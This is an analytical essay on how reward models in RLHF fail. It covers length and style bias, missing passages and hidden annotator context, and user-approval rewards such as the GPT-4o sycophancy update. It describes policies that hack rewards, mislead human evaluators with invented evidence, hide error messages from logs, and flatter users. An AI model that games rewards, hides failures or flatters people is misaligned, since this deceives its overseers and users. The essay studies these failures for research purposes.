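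The Itch Scratching robot fell into the same trap, and it also turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

Tien and colleagues then removed the inputs that have no influence on the true reward, which they call distractors. For Reacher, these are the joint angles, the joint speeds and the target's coordinates. The reward model still received the fingertip's position relative to the target. Removing all the distractors greatly improved the policy, and the more of them remained, the worse it did. Validation and test accuracy also rose, but only slightly, so they gave little indication of how much the policy would improve. In Feeding, removing distractors didn't help, because the main error involved an input that the reward model needed.

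Withholding information from the reward model does not generally help either. In one Feeding experiment, the policy succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model could observe the food and 4.0% when it could not. In Itch Scratching, adding an input that indicated whether the robot had just scratched the spot greatly improved the policy.

### Experiments in which accuracy rose and the policy got worse

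Other results from Tien and colleagues do show accuracy and performance moving in opposite directions. One comes from varying the amount of preference data.

| Task | Comparisons | Pairwise test accuracy | True reward of the policy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 0.939 | −13.3 | 0.040 |
| Reacher | 7,140 | 0.962 | −11.9 | 0.053 |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 0.966 | −42.7 | 0.100 |
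| Feeding | 780 | 0.891 | −153.0 | 0.057 |
| Feeding | 7,140 | 0.960 | −45.4 | 0.437 |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 0.976 | −27.4 | 0.603 |

In Reacher, increasing the number of comparisons from 7,140 to 52,326 raised accuracy slightly but made the true reward much worse. This evidence is limited because accuracy rose by only about seven of the 1,770 test pairs, each figure averages only three training runs, and the success rate went up. In Feeding, accuracy and both measures of performance improved.

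In a third task, a simulated animal learns to run. With the largest dataset, validation accuracy rose from 0.993 to 0.997 while the success rate fell from 0.647 to 0.330. But this time the reward model scored the expert policy far above the trained one (816 against 191). It had ranked the two correctly, and the optimiser had failed to find the better behaviour, so Tien and colleagues attribute the failure to the training of the policy.

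Experiments with imperfect judges provide stronger evidence. One simulated judge chose at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of always preferring the better run, and another skipped pairs in which both runs were poor. Test accuracy was at least as high with these judges as with a perfect one, but the policies were far worse. Across the whole experiment, some reward models with a validation accuracy of 0.995 trained worse policies than others that had less data and an accuracy of 0.985. More data from the random judge led to worse policies, even though fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong. Skipping poor pairs probably did harm because the reward model never learned to tell bad behaviour from worse, a distinction the policy needs early in training.

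They also measured how far each reward model was from the true reward, using EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores differences with no effect on the optimal policy. The reward model with the random judge was closer to the true reward than the one with the perfect judge on the recorded runs (0.136 against 0.165), but further away on behaviour that arose during policy training (0.164 against 0.130). In another experiment, enlarging the reward model reduced the distance from 0.233 to 0.210 on recorded runs but increased it from 0.598 to 0.707 on behaviour from policy training. Held-out accuracy can reflect only the distance on recorded runs.

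Two attempted fixes failed. Penalising the policy for going outside what the recorded runs covered made it perform worse, because it learned to exploit the penalty too. Adding comparisons with new runs from the latest policy, over 50 rounds, kept the test error very low but didn't fix the policy.

A follow-up, *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024), suggests that whether a reward model learns such a feature depends heavily on the random seed. In its small grid worlds, an agent walks to a goal carrying a glass of water, which ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stops. Since the recorded agents usually stop at the goal, a reward model may learn to reward calm water, which the agent can produce by standing still anywhere. In a task with lava to avoid, standard preference learning earned an average return of 8.70 over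 five seeds, with a standard deviation of 12.83. Chen and colleagues' own method, which chooses the most informative runs and has the judge rank them in a single ordered list, averaged 17.65 with a standard deviation of 1.97, although they call the statistical evidence for its advantage not particularly strong.

### How length predicts preference

A problem like that of the spinning arm also occurs in language models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied three datasets of paired answers. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions. Stack contains technical answers ranked by Stack Exchange upvotes. RLCD contains synthetic conversations in which a language model was prompted to write a better and a worse reply.

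Always choosing the longer answer agrees with the recorded preference 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. Trained reward models reached 61.5%, 70% and 80% respectively. Length is a modest predictor of preference, but the reward models relied on it heavily. Across sets of eight answers to the same prompt, score and length had an average correlation of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 on the three datasets. Singhal and colleagues traced this reliance to training. The reward models learned little from most pairs, and in most of the pairs they did learn to order confidently, people had preferred the longer answer. When a reward model was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher.

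Policies then learned to write longer answers. After PPO, the average answer from a seven-billion-parameter Llama grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much reward rose within each band. These within-band gains made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from answers moving into longer bands.

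"A Long Way to Go" also replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length, 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when the answer has L tokens. On the three datasets, simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models preferred the resulting policies to the starting policy 56%, 59% and 64% of the time. Policies trained on real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63% of the time, so the reward models did not clearly beat the length formula on these datasets and with this judge.

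### What happens when developers remove length

Singhal and colleagues tried three ways to make reward models depend less on length. *Balancing* discards pairs until, for each difference in length, people prefer the longer answer as often as the shorter one. *Augmentation* adds pairs in which an answer to the prompt beats an answer to some other prompt. *Truncation* keeps only pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence. The win rates below compare each policy with the one trained on the standard reward model. Win rates of 44% and of 57% or more differ significantly from 50%.

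| Dataset | Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Correlation with length | Policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Standard | 61.5% | 0.72 | 50% |
| WebGPT | Balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | not reported |
| WebGPT | Augmented | 62.5% | 0.35 | 49% |
| WebGPT | Truncated | 58.8% | 0.67 | 44% |
| Stack | Standard | 70% | 0.55 | 50% |
| Stack | Balanced | 61.9% | −0.09 | 57% |
| Stack | Augmented | 72.6% | 0.37 | 58% |
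| Stack | Truncated | 59.5% | 0.31 | 44% |
| RLCD | Standard | 80% | 0.67 | 50% |
| RLCD | Balanced | 73.1% | 0.62 | 44% |
| RLCD | Augmented | 80% | 0.43 | 44% |
| RLCD | Truncated | 77.2% | 0.57 | 50% |

The balanced reward model for Stack lost eight points of accuracy but trained a better policy. That policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 257 for the standard policy. Simulated annotators may favour long answers, so the better policy's true win rate could be higher than 57%. Unlike the Reddit experiment, this one uses pairs of answers to the same question, so knowledge about the prompt can't account for the lost accuracy.

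But the Stack result is an exception even within this paper, which reports policy results for eight altered reward models. Accuracy and policy quality changed in the same direction for four of them, and clearly in opposite directions only for the Stack model. For the other three, accuracy or the win rate changed by at most one point. Lowering a reward model's correlation with length doesn't always improve the policy either. The augmented RLCD model was as accurate as the standard one and depended less on length, but it trained a worse policy.

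*ODIN* (2024) removed length from the reward with almost no loss of accuracy. Its reward model has two outputs, one for quality and one for length, which share a network and are trained so that their sum predicts people's preferences. One penalty pushes the length output to follow the number of tokens and the quality output to be uncorrelated with it. A second penalty keeps the two outputs from using the same internal features. Developers then discard the length output and train the policy on the quality output alone.

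The correlation between reward and length fell to −0.03, and pairwise accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% on test pairs where people preferred the longer answer, but rose from 39.3% to 45.4% where they preferred the shorter one. Overall accuracy fell because people preferred the longer answer in 66% of the pairs. If the two kinds of pairs had been equally common, it would have risen from about 63.1% to 63.9%. Whether removing a bias raises or lowers accuracy therefore depends partly on how often the bias favors the preferred answer in the test data.

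Policies trained with *ODIN*'s reward model improved. The paper compares policies whose answers have similar average lengths, so that the judge's own preference for length doesn't affect the result. When answers averaged about 210 tokens or more, GPT-4 rated the best *ODIN* policies above the best policies trained with the ordinary reward model, even though the search for good training settings was larger for the ordinary model. Eight students who judged answers to 60 prompts per comparison also preferred the *ODIN* policies, more strongly when answers were longer. At an average of 230 tokens, the *ODIN* policies scored 34.6% on TruthfulQA, compared with 33.9% for the ordinary ones. The policies were based on Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023.

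### Newer reward models and other biases

Newer reward models still depend on length. Fein and colleagues report correlations with length of 0.27 to 0.47 in four sets of results, for models they say were trained to have no length bias. Their own correction raised one of these correlations from 0.369 to 0.441.

Style also affects a reward model's scores. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many points an open-source reward model adds for various features. With other features held constant, eloquence added 0.81 points and harmlessness added 2.09. Eloquence had added 1.40 points before the model trained on preferences for helpful and harmless replies, so good preference data reduced this bias without removing it. Rewriting replies in a more positive tone made the reward model more likely to disagree with people.

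Such features remain tempting because they raise accuracy. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave ten models four extra inputs: a reply's length, its toxicity score, whether it was a refusal, and its similarity in meaning to the prompt. For the best model, pairwise accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.83 and AUC from 0.74 to 0.84. Adding length alone brought accuracy to 0.75. These gains are much larger than those *KARMA* reports from forum and time, but a policy can produce every one of these features, for example by refusing harmless requests or repeating the words of the question. Oprea and Bâra didn't train a policy with their reward models, so their results don't show whether the extra accuracy would help one.

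*CoLD* (2025) lists the usual remedies for length bias. The simplest subtracts a fixed penalty per token. Others estimate the typical reward for answers of similar length and subtract that, or train a second model to absorb the bias. Recent papers that report both reward-model scores and effects on policies give a mixed picture:

- *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) brought the correlation with length down to 0.468, the lowest of the methods it compared. It then trained two Llama policies of eight billion parameters with PPO and found that removing length bias preserved or improved their reasoning and knowledge.
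- *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts the individual neurons that carry a bias while the reward model is scoring. For length, exclamation marks and overlap, it raised accuracy on the benchmark pairs where the bias doesn't help and left overall accuracy intact. For a bias concerning paragraphs, accuracy on those pairs fell, yet the adjustment had a positive effect on downstream alignment tests.

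The paragraph result is the closest recent parallel to Stack, but it concerns formatting instead of length. A developer who relied only on the benchmark would have rejected an adjustment that helped.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows how closely a policy follows any dependence on length that remains in its reward. It trains a policy on mathematics problems, using the output of a critic, a network that estimates how good a solution is, as the reward. In the critic's training data, long solutions were less often correct, so the critic scored short ones higher. Four runs subtracted different amounts of this bias. Without any correction, the policy's answers became 35.2% shorter. With partial corrections, they became 4.2% shorter in one run and 12.8% longer in another, and with the full correction they became 33.6% longer. The correction had reduced the bias towards short answers among correct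 solutions but created a bias towards long answers among incorrect ones. A reward can therefore have zero correlation with length on average and still contain biases that a policy can exploit. In one run, the policy's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 21.2 to 16.2.

### When length is quality

Length is arguably not a bias, because people may prefer a longer answer for a step, warning or example that a shorter one omits. Removing length from the reward would then remove part of what they want.

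Singhal and colleagues' length-only experiment gives this objection some support. On WebGPT, the policy trained purely on length wrote 118 tokens on average and beat the starting policy 56% of the time. Taking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy gave 141 tokens and won only 48%. The length reward had evidently changed more than length. Without the KL penalty, however, the policy wrote 167 tokens and won 53%, and on RLCD removing the penalty cut the win rate from 64% to 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty rules out repetitive text, which the starting policy would rarely write, and so leaves more description as the main way to get longer. (On Stack, the penalty made almost no difference.)

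If this is right, length is a good sign of quality when answers grow longer in the way people's answers do. A useful extra step makes an answer longer and better, while padding only makes it longer. A preference dataset contains few answers that someone padded to raise a reward model's score, so the model can't learn the difference from it. To find out, one would have to lengthen an answer without adding content and ask people whether they like it more, as de Haan and colleagues propose doing with the brake light.

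A sensible correction would remove the reward for length itself and keep the reward for what the extra words contain. *ODIN*'s human study suggests this is possible, since people preferred its policies at equal length. But forcing the quality score to have no correlation with length is crude, because it treats a request for a proof the same as a request for a date. One method listed in *CoLD* instead separates length from quality, then recombines them in proportions that depend on the prompt.

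### Features a policy can and cannot produce

Even a tiny preference for length can have large effects. Suppose a reward model adds 0.002 points per token. If two answers are otherwise equal but one is 100 tokens longer, the longer one scores 0.2 points higher, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a 55% chance of being preferred. That would hardly affect the reward model's accuracy. But Singhal and colleagues trained their policies with a KL coefficient of 0.04, at which the optimal policy multiplies the longer answer's probability relative to the shorter one's by e⁵, about 148.

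A subreddit's name can distort the reward model's scores, but a policy can't change the name to raise its score. Checking how the reward model ranks existing replies to the same prompt should therefore reveal most of the damage. That check isn't enough for length, formatting or joint speed, because the extreme cases appear only after a policy has begun to produce them.

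## Missing context, and using metadata without rewarding it

Removing an input can stop a reward model from rewarding the wrong thing, but it can also leave the reward model unable to distinguish good responses from bad ones. It then rewards features that usually accompany good responses, and the policy learns to produce those features.

### Judging answers without the passage

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a policy on reading-comprehension questions from the QuALITY dataset. Each question concerns a passage of about 5,000 tokens and offers two answers. The policy, a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, picked an answer and argued for it. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the replies of two chatbots.

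To test the policies, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question to read the argument, consult the passage and decide which answer was correct. After training on the Chatbot Arena reward model, the evaluators approved the policy's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, the rate at which evaluators accepted the wrong answer rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. With the other reward model, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained policies invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Wen, Zhong and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF can teach a policy to mislead people even when nobody intends it to.

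Researchers who later re-examined the code disputed that this was ordinary RLHF. Neither reward model received the passage. Each scored the argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself, so it could reward plausibility but couldn't check correctness. The policy received only the first 482 tokens of each passage. The critics had GPT-4o check these shortened passages, and it judged that 86–89% of them no longer settled the question. A policy that guessed on those questions and answered all the others correctly would be right only about 56% of the time.

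The critics first reproduced the original pattern with the Chatbot Arena reward model. The reward rose while correctness fell slightly. They then gave the full passage to both the reward model and the policy, switched to a newer Llama that could read texts that long, and had the policy reason before answering. Correctness rose from 49% to 72%.

The critics also ran the new set-up with the passages withheld and shortened as before. Correctness stayed close to chance, so the improvement depended on the passage. But correctness didn't fall as reward rose, so the newer Llama or the new prompts had already removed that pattern. The critics didn't test giving the passage to the reward model alone, so their results can't separate the effect of the reward model lacking it from the effect of the policy lacking it. They also didn't repeat the human study. They counted a run as reward hacking only if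 correctness fell, whereas the original claim requires only that people approve more often while correctness stays flat.

The original researchers replied that they had withheld the passage on purpose. They argued that people with little time can't check a long article either, that earlier studies had used judges without access to the text, and that many training frameworks shorten inputs. The critics had already objected that the judges in one of those studies had other help, such as debates and a tool for verifying quotations. The critics also complained that the paper never mentions the missing passage. An appendix does list the reward models' inputs without it, but a reader could hardly have learned the set-up from that list, because it also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, and the policy did receive part of it.

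It is reasonable to study reward models that lack information. But the evaluators in this experiment had the passage in front of them, so the reward models had less to go on than the people whose approval they stood in for. The human results show that a policy trained in this way can mislead people. They are weak evidence about RLHF with a reward model that receives the relevant text. (The same paper found a similar effect in programming, where evaluators' acceptance of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The critics found shortened inputs there too but didn't rerun that experiment.)

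An input can be useful to the policy even if it is the same for every reply to a prompt. A passage and a subreddit's name are both constant in this way. The passage determines which reply deserves the higher reward, whereas a forum's generosity with votes cancels out when replies to the same prompt are compared.

### When the annotators lack the information

Giving the reward model more information doesn't help if the people who supplied the judgements never had it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case with an assistant that installs software. The annotator reads only a log, and the assistant can keep error messages out of it.

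Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failed installation is worth −5 to the user and an untouched system is worth 0. If the log contains the error, the annotator values the result at −5. If the log is empty, the annotator thinks there is a 10% chance of a concealed failure and a 90% chance that the assistant did nothing, and values the result at −0.5. Concealing the error raises the annotator's estimate by 4.5 points without changing the outcome. A reward model that predicts these judgements perfectly will reward concealment, even if it receives the complete record of what the assistant did.

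Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which a policy gives up some true reward to make its good work visible, for example by filling the log with detail that the user doesn't want. Suppose that what happened fully determines what the annotator observes. They prove that if standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons then produces a policy that is not truly optimal, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a truly optimal policy that RLHF would reject.

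The paper's proposed remedy is to model what the annotator believes after reading the log. In four toy tests, this method led to the best policy three times and standard RLHF never did, although the paper attributes one of the three successes to luck. The method also requires developers to know the annotator's beliefs, which they rarely do. Showing annotators the full record would be simpler when they have time to read it.

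### Hidden context and the Borda count

Sometimes annotators have all the information they need, but the reward model lacks information about the annotators. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context, meaning anything that affects the judgements but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. It includes who made a comparison, when, and under what instructions.

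Their main example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. The numbers below are invented.

| Users | Share of users | Value of essay advice | Value of grant information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| Lower income | 20% | 0 | 6 |
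| Average over all users | | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Grant information has the higher average value. If users choose between the two replies according to the Bradley-Terry formula, higher-income users choose the essay advice 73% of the time, because it is worth one point more to them. Lower-income users choose the grant information 99.8% of the time. Over all users, the essay advice wins 59% of comparisons, so a reward model without income data scores it higher, and the policy learns to leave out the grant.

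In this example, giving the reward model each user's income makes it more accurate and the policy better. The reward model can learn that essay advice scores one point higher in one group and grant information scores six points higher in the other, which raises its pairwise accuracy from 59% to 78%. A policy that also receives the income can give each group what it needs. A policy that doesn't will still get more reward by mentioning the grant, because grant information scores 0.4 points higher on average across users.

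The example assumes that the more consistently users choose a reply, the more strongly they prefer it. A user who always picks the shorter reply but hardly cares would appear to care as much as the student who needs the grant. If each group always chose its favourite, we couldn't tell from the comparisons how strongly each group preferred it, and even a reward model with income data would have no basis for weighing six points against one.

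Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when context is hidden, a reward model trained with Bradley-Terry learns to rank responses by their Borda count, given unlimited data in which every pair of responses is compared equally often. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another response. The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates the same way.

The Borda count follows the majority when there are two responses, but it can overrule the majority when there are three. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a blunt reply to a polite one, and the polite one to a rambling one. The other 40% rank the polite reply first, the rambling one second and the blunt one last. The blunt reply beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. The polite reply beats the blunt one 40% of the time and the rambling one every time, so its average is 70%.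 The reward model therefore scores the polite reply highest. If the rambling reply were removed, the blunt reply would score highest, even though everyone ranks the rambling reply below the polite one.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the same weakness in the Borda count, which can reject an option that beats every other option head to head. It also notes that an election has a short list of candidates, while a language model can produce an enormous range of responses and changes as developers collect data. The theorem is therefore a guide to what happens in practice, but it doesn't predict any particular reward model's exact scores.

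Hidden context isn't always harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if it adds the same kind of independent random variation to the value of every response, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. Hidden context causes problems when it affects some responses much more than others, as income does with the grant.

They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A reward model trained on both kinds of judgement, without labels to distinguish them, scored the harmful reply higher on 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgements did so on 3.7%, but it judged helpfulness with 49.5% accuracy, no better than guessing.

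Their remedy doesn't require developers to record the context. The reward model predicts a range of scores for each response, and the developer uses a value near the bottom of that range. This penalises replies that score well under one set of instructions and badly under the other. In the better of two versions, the share of harmful preferences fell to 13.4%, but accuracy on helpfulness, the usual measure, was 66.2%, slightly below the standard model's 68.2%. These figures describe how the reward models rank existing replies. The experiment didn't use the reward models to train policies.

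### Telling the model which community is judging

*ComPO* (2024) collected preferences from Reddit communities in five domains and supplied the hidden context by tuning language models on each preference together with the community it came from. Human and model judges preferred the resulting outputs. In examples that the human judges unanimously favoured, the tuned models adopted the community's tone, while the baseline gave generic, unhelpful answers.

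This seems to contradict *KARMA*, in which a reward model given the forum and time predicted votes better but trained one clearly worse policy. One important difference is that *ComPO*'s language models themselves received the community as context, so they could learn to answer each community differently. *KARMA* doesn't say whether its policies received the forum's name. *ComPO* also learned from preferences between responses, whereas *KARMA* classified single comments.

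When a variable predicts the judgement but isn't itself part of quality, a developer can leave it out, control for it when choosing the training data, or train with it and neutralise it afterwards.

### Leaving the variable out

Scott and Roberts took this approach in their text-only reward model. It takes little work, and nobody has to invent a forum name when the policy trains on ordinary chat. It makes sense if the best reply doesn't depend on the omitted variable and the remaining text doesn't reveal it.

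Both assumptions are doubtful for subreddits. A question about sourdough reveals roughly where it was posted. Norms of tone also differ between forums, so a reward model that isn't given the forum's name has to infer that forum's norms from the text or learn an average weighted toward the forums that supplied the most comments.

### Controlling for it when building pairs

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains 385,563 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 subreddits. Comments posted early tend to score higher because more people see them, so the dataset includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. A comment posted at noon that has 80 points is probably better liked than one posted at nine that has 50. If the nine o'clock comment had the 80 points, its head start could explain the difference, and the pair would be left out.

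Both comments in a pair reply to the same post, so the pairing also removes any advantage from a popular post or a forum where users upvote freely. *KARMA*'s labels, which compare a comment with its parent, don't adjust for when a reply was posted.

The preferred comment was written no earlier than the other, as *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) correctly states. One line of the dataset's own documentation reverses this rule, saying that the preferred comment was written "no later than" the other, and *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same mistake. A field in the dataset confirms the correct version. It records how many seconds after the less preferred comment the preferred one appeared, and the documentation states that this number is never negative. Under the reversed rule, every label would favour the comment that had had more time to collect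 votes.

This method assumes that being posted earlier never lowers a comment's score. If most readers reach a thread late and see the newest comments first, the later comment may score higher because more readers saw it. The method also discards every pair in which the earlier comment scored higher, including those in which it was better.

The rule replaces the old shortcut with a new one, because the preferred comment in every pair is the later one, apart from ties. A reward model that received both posting times could reach almost perfect pairwise accuracy without using the comments' text. Developers who control for time in this way must therefore withhold the posting times from the reward model. The text may still reveal some of this information, since phrases such as "as others have said" are more common in later comments.

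Controlling for time doesn't remove other influences on votes. According to the Stanford documentation, people can see a comment's current score and tend to add to a high one, and the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one. *Data Checklist* found that length still carries information about which comment people preferred, more than it does in a dataset where paid workers judged chatbot replies for helpfulness, so the length corrections described earlier would still be needed.

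### Training with it and holding it fixed

Recommender systems face a similar problem with position. People click more often on whatever is at the top of a list, so a model trained on clicks can mistake a good position for a good item. Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, describe how YouTube dealt with this. Alongside the main network they trained a small one, which KDnuggets' *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (2019) describes as a simple linear model that takes the video's position and the viewer's device. In its simplest form, the method predicts

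log-odds of a click = f(viewer, video) + h(position, device).

Here f measures how much the viewer is likely to want the video, and h accounts for the effect of where the video appeared. When the system later ranks new candidates, none of them has a position yet, so the developer gives them all the same h, or drops it, and ranks them by f.

Suppose viewers click on a mediocre video 20% of the time in first place and on a better one 10% of the time in fifth place. If moving from fifth place to first multiplies the odds of a click by four, viewers would click on the mediocre video only about 6% of the time in fifth place. The combined model can learn this and rank the better video higher. A model without position as an input would tend to favour the mediocre one. According to Machine Learning Frontiers, a newsletter on recommender systems, this two-part design comes from a 2019 Huawei paper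 about its app store.

The method works only if the two effects can be separated. The existing system puts videos in first place because it predicts that people will like them, so a video's position is also evidence of its appeal. If good videos almost always appear at the top, it is impossible to tell from the data how much of their success comes from position, and h may capture some of the effect that f should capture. Placing some videos at random would help separate the two, but Kumthekar and colleagues wanted to avoid such experiments.

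The simple sum also can't represent a variable that matters more for some items than for others. This is probably acceptable for the posting time of a Reddit comment. A reward model could use a small separate network for time, then ignore that network's output when scoring a policy's replies. *ODIN* applies the same idea to length, a feature of the response itself, by discarding its length output before training the policy.

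The sum is too simple for subreddits. It would remove the difference between generous and strict forums, but it would also prevent the reward model from learning that a joke suits one forum and not another. The model could learn this if the forum's name went into the main network, but then a fixed name or a blank field could distort the scores, as may have happened in *KARMA*.

### Which inputs a reward model should have

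A source passage and a posting time can both raise a reward model's accuracy, so accuracy alone can't show whether an input belongs in the model. It may also help to ask whether the best response depends on the input, whether the input will be present and keep its meaning during policy training, and whether the policy can change it.

| Input | Does the best response depend on it? | Is it present and meaningful in policy training? | Can the policy change it? |
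|---|---|---|---|
| Source passage | Yes | Yes, if developers supply enough of it | No, but it can misquote it |
| User profile | For advice, often; for facts, rarely | Only if the product has profiles | Not directly |
| Reply's posting time | Almost never | No | No |
| Subreddit | For tone, yes | For Reddit threads, yes; for ordinary chat, no | No |

The annotator, the reward model and the policy should all receive the source passage. If any of them lacks it, plausible arguments can replace correct ones. The policy can also invent quotations, so the reward model needs a way to check them against the passage. The QuALITY critics provided one by marking which quotations matched the text.

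The reward model should control for when a reply was posted or confine that effect to a separate term. But both the policy and the reward model should have the date of the question, because someone who asks about this year's tax deadline needs an answer that fits the year.

User profiles are useful where people need different things, as with the grant, but they become risky when they include opinions. If people approve of replies that agree with them, a reward model that is given their political views can predict approval more accurately by rewarding agreement. The best answer to a factual question doesn't depend on who asks, so the profile shouldn't change which answer scores highest, although it may reasonably affect how technical the explanation is. Profiles of comment authors raise a different problem, because a well-known commenter may attract votes through a reputation that a policy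 doesn't have.

Subreddit is the hardest case because a forum's name indicates both how generously its members vote and what tone they expect, and only the tone helps in choosing a reply. When a reward model is trained on pairs of replies to the same post, the forum's generosity doesn't help it predict which reply scored higher, but the expected tone still does. A developer could therefore include the forum's name as an input to a pairwise reward model, provided that the pairs also control for time.

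Such a reward model would suit a policy that trains on Reddit threads and is given their real forum names, but not one that trains on UltraChat, which has no forums. For ordinary chat, a plain description of the setting, such as a request for frank criticism, would convey the useful part of the information and still make sense outside Reddit. The Stanford documentation warns that a reward model trained on one subreddit predicts poorly on an unrelated one. Different norms between forums could explain this, as could differences in subject matter.

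The developer also has to decide whether a policy should follow a forum's norms. If a forum rewards insults, a reward model that is given the forum's name will predict the forum's votes more accurately, and a policy trained for that forum will become more insulting. The votes show what the members like, which may not be what the developer considers a good reply.

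## Predicting approval more closely: user feedback as a reward

People judge a chatbot while using it, by giving a thumbs-up or a heart, or by leaving. A reward model that predicted these reactions perfectly, including how they differ between two replies to the same prompt, would pass the within-prompt check described earlier. A policy trained on it could still get worse, because people sometimes approve of replies that are false or bad for them.

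Predicting approval more accurately can even cause the harm. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the reward is a quality score plus the predicted chance of a thumbs-up. In this invented example, a frank reply scores 1.0 for quality and gets a thumbs-up 30% of the time, while a flattering reply scores 0.8 and gets one 60% of the time. A crude model that predicts 40% for the frank reply and 50% for the flattering one rewards the frank reply more, by 1.4 to 1.3. A perfectly accurate model rewards the flattering reply more, by the same margin, so the policy learns to flatter.

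### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

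In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed the episode on too much attention to short-term feedback. It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also included changes meant to make better use of fresher data and of memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations.

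Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, so it probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

Most of the tests before launch revealed no problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new model in a small A/B test, which gives the model to some users and compares their reactions with those of other users. But OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and the new reward had trained the model to win that kind of approval, so a good result was to be expected whether or not the model had improved.

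Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI hadn't explicitly made part of their testing. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy either. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' reactions. It went with the users' reactions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

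The company then changed its release process. It said it would treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations, gave hands-on testing more weight and planned an optional early trial for some users. In its first account, the company had promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily in training.

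In this case, a closer fit to user approval coincided with worse behaviour, but OpenAI published no accuracy figures for its reward models, so the case doesn't measure the trade-off. OpenAI also didn't publish a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from that signal rather than from memory or fresher data.

Replacing users with paid annotators would not necessarily remove the problem either. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary preference datasets also reward sycophancy, and conflicting findings on whether models are already sycophantic before they are trained on preference data. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that labels collected within a single session favour agreement and immediate comfort, regardless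 of later effects on the person.

### Love reactions at Meta

An experiment at Meta provides many of the numbers missing from OpenAI's accounts. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a reply, which Meta calls a love reaction, and do so on about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama to predict these reactions. They chose hearts over thumbs-up because hearts had a slightly stronger link to whether new users were still active in their second week.

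The reward model had an AUC of 0.85 on 5,000 conversations that took place after its training data ended. This figure may be based on very few love reactions, since 5,000 messages would contain about five at the usual rate and the paper doesn't give the actual number. The AUC also pools different conversations, so the model gets credit for predicting that companionship attracts more love reactions than, say, homework.

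A second test is more convincing. Han and colleagues had ten earlier versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the reward model's scores for each version. The averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in love reactions that Meta had measured in live tests of those versions. Because the prompts were the same, any difference in score had to come from the replies.

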